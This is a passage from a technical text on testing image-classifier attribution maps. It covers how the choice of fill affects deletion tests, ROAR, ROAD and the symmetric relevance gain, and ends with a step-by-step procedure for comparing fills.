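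Zhang and Nanda showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of replacement values can change the conclusion. They studied how GPT-2 models recall facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. They corrupted the prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which parts recovered it. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's name, a group of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network stood out as the place where the fact was recovered. The same layers stood out much less when they replaced the name with that of a different subject. Noise produces a subject unlike any the model was trained on, so those layers may have been restoring some ordinary processing rather than the fact. Researchers who used only noise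 could reasonably have concluded that those layers store the fact.

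## Testing an explanation when the test also needs a fill

The deletion test, the usual check on an attribution map, replaces the top-ranked features, so it also needs a fill. If the test and the method that produced the map both use grey patches, a good result may mean only that the classifier reacted to grey the same way twice.

### When the map and the test share a fill

Suppose replacing region A of an image with grey lowers a classifier's score by 0.4, and replacing region B with grey lowers it by 0.1. With inpainted content, the drops are 0.05 for A and 0.3 for B. A sliding-patch map made with grey then ranks A first, and one made with inpainting ranks B first. A deletion test starts by replacing each map's top-ranked region. If the test uses grey, the score drops by 0.4 for the grey map and 0.1 for the inpainting map. If it uses inpainting, the score drops by 0.05 for the grey map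 and 0.3 for the inpainting map. Each map is bound to do best at the first step of a test that uses its own fill, because that step repeats the measurement that produced the ranking.

FIDO's test had this problem because it used the same GAN inpainter as FIDO's best variant. Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of attribution in 1,533 photographs, and that variant needed the fewest pixels to lower the score by a given amount. They concede that it may be better adapted to the test, but reply that FIDO with the VAE, or with the average of nearby pixels, also beat the simple fills. This only partly answers the concern, because those two fills also continue the surroundings, and so resemble the GAN's fill more than grey or random colours do.

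Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test had the opposite mismatch, since it used a grey fill even for maps made with inpainting. The inpainted maps' better scores on this test are more convincing than they would be if the test had also used inpainting.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured the size of this advantage. They computed Shapley values for a ResNet-50 with four fills and tested each set of maps with all four. The table's columns are the fills used in the test, and each value is the difference from the map whose fill matches the test.

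| Fill in the map | Average colour | Random training photo | Colour from the same image | Simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | −0.065 | −0.007 | −0.070 |
| Random training photo | −0.001 | 0 | +0.002 | −0.048 |
| Colour from the same image | −0.011 | −0.061 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Simple inpainting | −0.044 | −0.072 | −0.036 | 0 |

The matching map came first in three columns and very nearly first in the other. The ranking of average colour and inpainting reverses between the first and last columns, so tests of this kind can't settle which makes better maps. They can still detect larger differences. With inpainting as the test fill, the worst of the four Shapley maps scored 0.40, while the best map from any other kind of method scored 0.35.

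### Most important first or least important first

A deletion test can also remove the least important features first. If the map is good, the score should then stay high for as long as possible. The two orders test different ends of the ranking, and a map may identify the important features well but rank the unimportant ones poorly.

Blücher and colleagues give an example with three common explanation methods, including gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradient measures how strongly the model responds to a small change in each pixel. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

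| Fill and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photo, most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training photo, least important first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, most important first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion, least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of these tests and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that people who want to promote a method can therefore choose the test on which it does best.

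A steep early fall in the score may not be a good sign. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, found in a test with a simple inpainting fill that integrated gradients lowered the score fastest at first and then stalled. The review links this to adversarial examples, which occlusion and LRP did not produce. Integrated gradients had apparently found pixels whose replacement fools the network, rather than the evidence for the class.

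### Comparing both orders with random removal

Part of the disagreement between removal orders comes from arithmetic. Let M be the area under the curve when the most important features are removed first, L the area when the least important are removed first, and R the average area when the order is random. M can't fall below 0 and L can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain over random removal is R for most-important-first and 1 − R for least-important-first.

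If a fill makes the score collapse whichever features it covers, R might be 0.1. The most-important-first test then has a range of only 0.1 in which to separate good maps from random ones. With a gentle fill and an R of 0.8, the least-important-first test has the narrow range. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains together and call the result the *symmetric relevance gain*:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

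R cancels out. If M is 0.1, R is 0.3 and L is 0.6, the gains are 0.2 and 0.3, and the SRG is 0.5. (One formula in the paper has the "higher better" and "lower better" labels for M and L swapped, but its figure agrees with the account here.)

The study tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four numbers of image pieces and two ResNet-50s. These produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the most important features were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. With the SRG, there were 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

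This makes papers easier to compare, but a consistent ranking could still be wrong. M and L both come from filled images, so the fill still affects the classifier. The earlier table used the SRG, and matching fills still had an advantage of up to 0.07. Combining the two orders also hides the difference between deletion and preservation, so anyone who made a map for one of those questions should also report both areas.

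Blücher and colleagues also use R to rate the fills, since a high R means that the network still predicts the class after random pieces are removed. Diffusion had the highest R, and on a vision transformer it behaved much like dropping tokens. As with the random-pixel test described earlier, a high R counts in a fill's favour only if another test shows that the fill removes the evidence.

### Retraining the classifier

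None of this changes the fact that the classifier never saw filled images in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to train a new one that has. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
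3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images. Repeat this five times.
4. Measure its average accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map.

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent on such images. The remaining pixels therefore still held plenty of information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

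In ROAR's tests, maps from gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient that drops negative signals) did worse than random maps at every level on all three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants of it, one that squares the maps before averaging and one that takes their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random.

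The test requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, half of them for a version of the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels, with three trainings for each combination. These 120 trainings were too many to run on ImageNet, so the comparison used the small images of CIFAR-10.

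A more basic objection is that ROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels give a new classifier, although the map was meant to describe the original one. In the earlier example with two identical features, the model f = x₁ uses only the first. A correct map ranks x₁ first, but when x₁ is removed, a retrained model can use x₂ without losing accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct map no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and they test several levels of removal to catch the sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant copy is removed.

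Their own validation shows how far the two questions can diverge. They generated data with 16 features x from

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the sign of z is the class, only the first four entries of **a** are non-zero, and η is noise shared by all 16 features. They then removed the twelve uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held up until the informative features began to go. They count the quick fall as an error that ROAR corrects.

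The formula suggests otherwise. If the small noise ε is independent for each feature, the best linear model gives feature j a weight proportional to

$$a_j - d_j\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

which is generally not zero even where a_j is. The model uses the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel the shared noise in the other four, so replacing them really does deprive it of something it uses. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR gave the right answer about the data, and the cheaper test was closer to the truth about the original model.

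### Class information in the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the filled area, which is the leak described among the measures. Rong and colleagues tested how much a mask reveals by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it identified the class almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the photographs. Another small network could tell pixels filled with the average colour from original ones almost perfectly, so a retrained classifier can easily detect the mask.

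This probably explains why, in a ROAR test of the same maps, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 75 per cent with a tenth of the pixels replaced and still 74 per cent with seven tenths replaced. A map that outlines the object well can score badly because the outline reveals the class. Random masks reveal nothing about the class, so this may partly explain the finding that gradient maps are worse than random.

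Rong and colleagues' solution, *noisy linear imputation*, makes the filled pixels harder to spot. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

A direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one, and the weights add up to 1. If some of the neighbours are missing too, they stay in the equation as unknowns, and the computer solves all the equations together.

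For example, take a vertical edge with brightness 100 on the left and 160 on the right, and remove two adjacent pixels p and q, one on each side. Their equations are

$$p = 93.3 + \tfrac{q}{6}, \qquad q = 123.3 + \tfrac{p}{6}$$

which give p = 117 and q = 143. The row now reads 100, 117, 143, 160, so the fill has softened the edge without leaving a flat patch. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

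Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with several versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlations between versions, where 1 again means that both versions ranked the methods in the same order.

| Versions compared | Average colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
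| Retrained against not, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, they dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD ("remove and debias"). Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR, or 0.9 per cent of the time. The paper's text gives 0.7 per cent, which matches a comparison with retraining on the linear fill, a slightly slower procedure than ROAR.

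The rankings with and without retraining agree more closely than the accuracies do. For SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, accuracy with a tenth of the pixels replaced was 68 per cent without retraining and 70 per cent with it. With nine tenths replaced, it was 25 per cent without retraining and 60 per cent with it. ROAD is therefore more reliable when it removes few pixels. Results were mixed on Food-101, a set of larger photographs. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely, but without retraining, the two removal orders agreed slightly less with the linear fill than with average colour.

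Rong and colleagues also tried a GAN, which hid the mask even better than the linear fill. However, it added features, such as new markings on a dog, and produced visible artefacts when 90 per cent of the pixels were missing. They kept the linear fill because those artefacts could distort the test again. A realistic generator isn't necessarily a better fill for the test, which has to work at every level of removal.

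### Higher scores for blurred maps

Hiding the mask better does not stop a test from favoring masks of a certain shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the image. A blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original. Yet in the 2026 version of the paper, the blurred map scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

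This is probably because scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, while a solid block is not. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues replaced half of each image, without using a model to choose the pixels, and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the pixels were scattered at random and 28 per cent when they formed a random rectangle.

This casts doubt on the two methods that did best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image, so some of the advantage may have come from the shape of the removed regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised a similar suspicion about smooth maps. After smoothing, the maps from its proposed method did as well on ROAR as those from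 the two leading methods.

The 81 comparisons don't rule out that some gains from blurring are deserved. Averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate without adding information, and blurring a noisy map may likewise give a better ranking of regions. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain no information to clean up. Scoring random masks of about the same shape as those from the map is therefore a useful control.

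### Data with a known answer

On artificial data, an investigator can know the right attribution and compare the map with it directly. Geiger and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the exact healthy version of every diseased input. They moved the baseline for integrated gradients step by step from that healthy version, through their generated approximations, to all zeros, and the attributions got steadily worse. They also prove a matching limit,

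$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x;b) - \mathrm{IG}(x;\mathrm{CF}^*)\rVert \le C\,\lVert b - \mathrm{CF}^*\rVert$$

where b is the baseline, CF* the true healthy version and C a constant that depends on the model and the input. The standard of comparison is the attribution from the true healthy version, so the error has to be zero there whatever the classifier does. The experiment is most useful for showing that the generated baselines fall between the true one and zeros. It can't show that a healthy baseline is the right choice for every question.

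Researchers can also design artificial data to expose a known weakness in explanation methods. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a test set with a misleading feature that covers more pixels than the real one and varies less in position, so a classifier can easily pick it up. Many counterfactual methods favor small changes, so they may alter the smaller, real feature even if the classifier relies on the misleading one.

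Knowing how the data arose is different from knowing what the model learned. One way to find out what a classifier learned is to make test images in which the two features point to different classes and see which one its prediction matches. A simpler option is to write the model by hand, for example f = x₁. The correct attributions then depend on whether the question calls for a marginal or a conditional fill. In the earlier example, where two features agree 90 per cent of the time, they are (0.5, 0) for a marginal fill and (0.3, 0.2) for a conditional one. A method should be judged against the correct attributions for the question it is meant to answer.

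Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. Simple shapes on a plain background are easy to fill, so a generator that handles them perfectly may still fail on photographs.

### A procedure for choosing and testing fills

No single test avoids all these problems, but running several can expose errors that any one of them would miss. Suppose we suspect that a classifier recognises polar bears partly by the snow.

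1. **State the question.** "Does the classifier still recognise this bear without snow?" calls for realistic backgrounds that contain none. "How much does the background add to what the bear already tells the classifier?" calls for a conditional fill, which will often be more snow.
2. **Choose two fills that suit the question and are likely to fail in different ways.** For the first question, one could be an inpainter told to paint grass, and the other real grass cut from other photographs. Grey and black are a poor pair, because both tend to push a convolutional network towards the same few classes.
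3. **Look at the filled images before looking at their scores.** Check for pieces of bear in the background, leftover snow and visible seams. If the inpainter can produce several fills for a mask, look at more than one.
4. **Measure class shift and residual information.** Fill random regions in a few hundred images and see whether the predicted classes drift. Then fill whole objects that the classifier is known to need and count how many it still recognises. Both checks have to use the classifier under study. Blücher and colleagues found that two ResNet-50s with the same design reacted very differently to average-colour patches, because one had learned to ignore them during more elaborate training.
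5. **Make a map with each fill and compare them.** Use a rank correlation or the overlap between the top-ranked regions. Also repeat one map with a different random seed, since the fill is responsible only for differences larger than those between seeds.
6. **Test both maps with a third fill that neither of them used.** ROAD's linear fill is cheap and suits small regions. Run the test in both orders, and include a random map and random blocks for comparison.
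7. **Report what survives.** Name the features that rank high with both fills and do better than the random controls in the test. Give the fills, the size of the regions and the test results, including attributions that appeared with only one fill.

This takes more work than a single map, but much less than ROAR. For one prediction and one suspected region, steps 1 to 4 and a comparison of the scores may be enough.

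### When the fills disagree

The first step is to check whether the fills measure different quantities. If they do, as with the lender's protected feature (0 with a marginal fill, 0.2 with a conditional one), the report should give both numbers and explain what each measures, because their average, 0.1, would measure neither quantity.

If the question is the same, the checks in step 4 may show that one fill is at fault. In the freight-car example, the classifier recognised the car against an inpainted background but not against a grey one. The classifier therefore doesn't need the exact background pixels, but it may still use the background. The inpainter may have restored the railway track, so a realistic background without track would test this.

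Sometimes two fills pass every check and still disagree. For the same region, one might lower the model's output by 0.30 and the other by 0.05. The region's importance then depends on what replaces it, and the two drops give some idea of how much. Choosing the map that looks more sensible would bring back the investigator's expectations. The fills may still support a broader claim, such as that a car matters more than the sky, even if they disagree about which part of the car matters most.

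Agreement between two fills isn't proof either, because they can share a fault. For example, two inpainters trained on similar photographs might both restore the snow that was removed from behind a polar bear.
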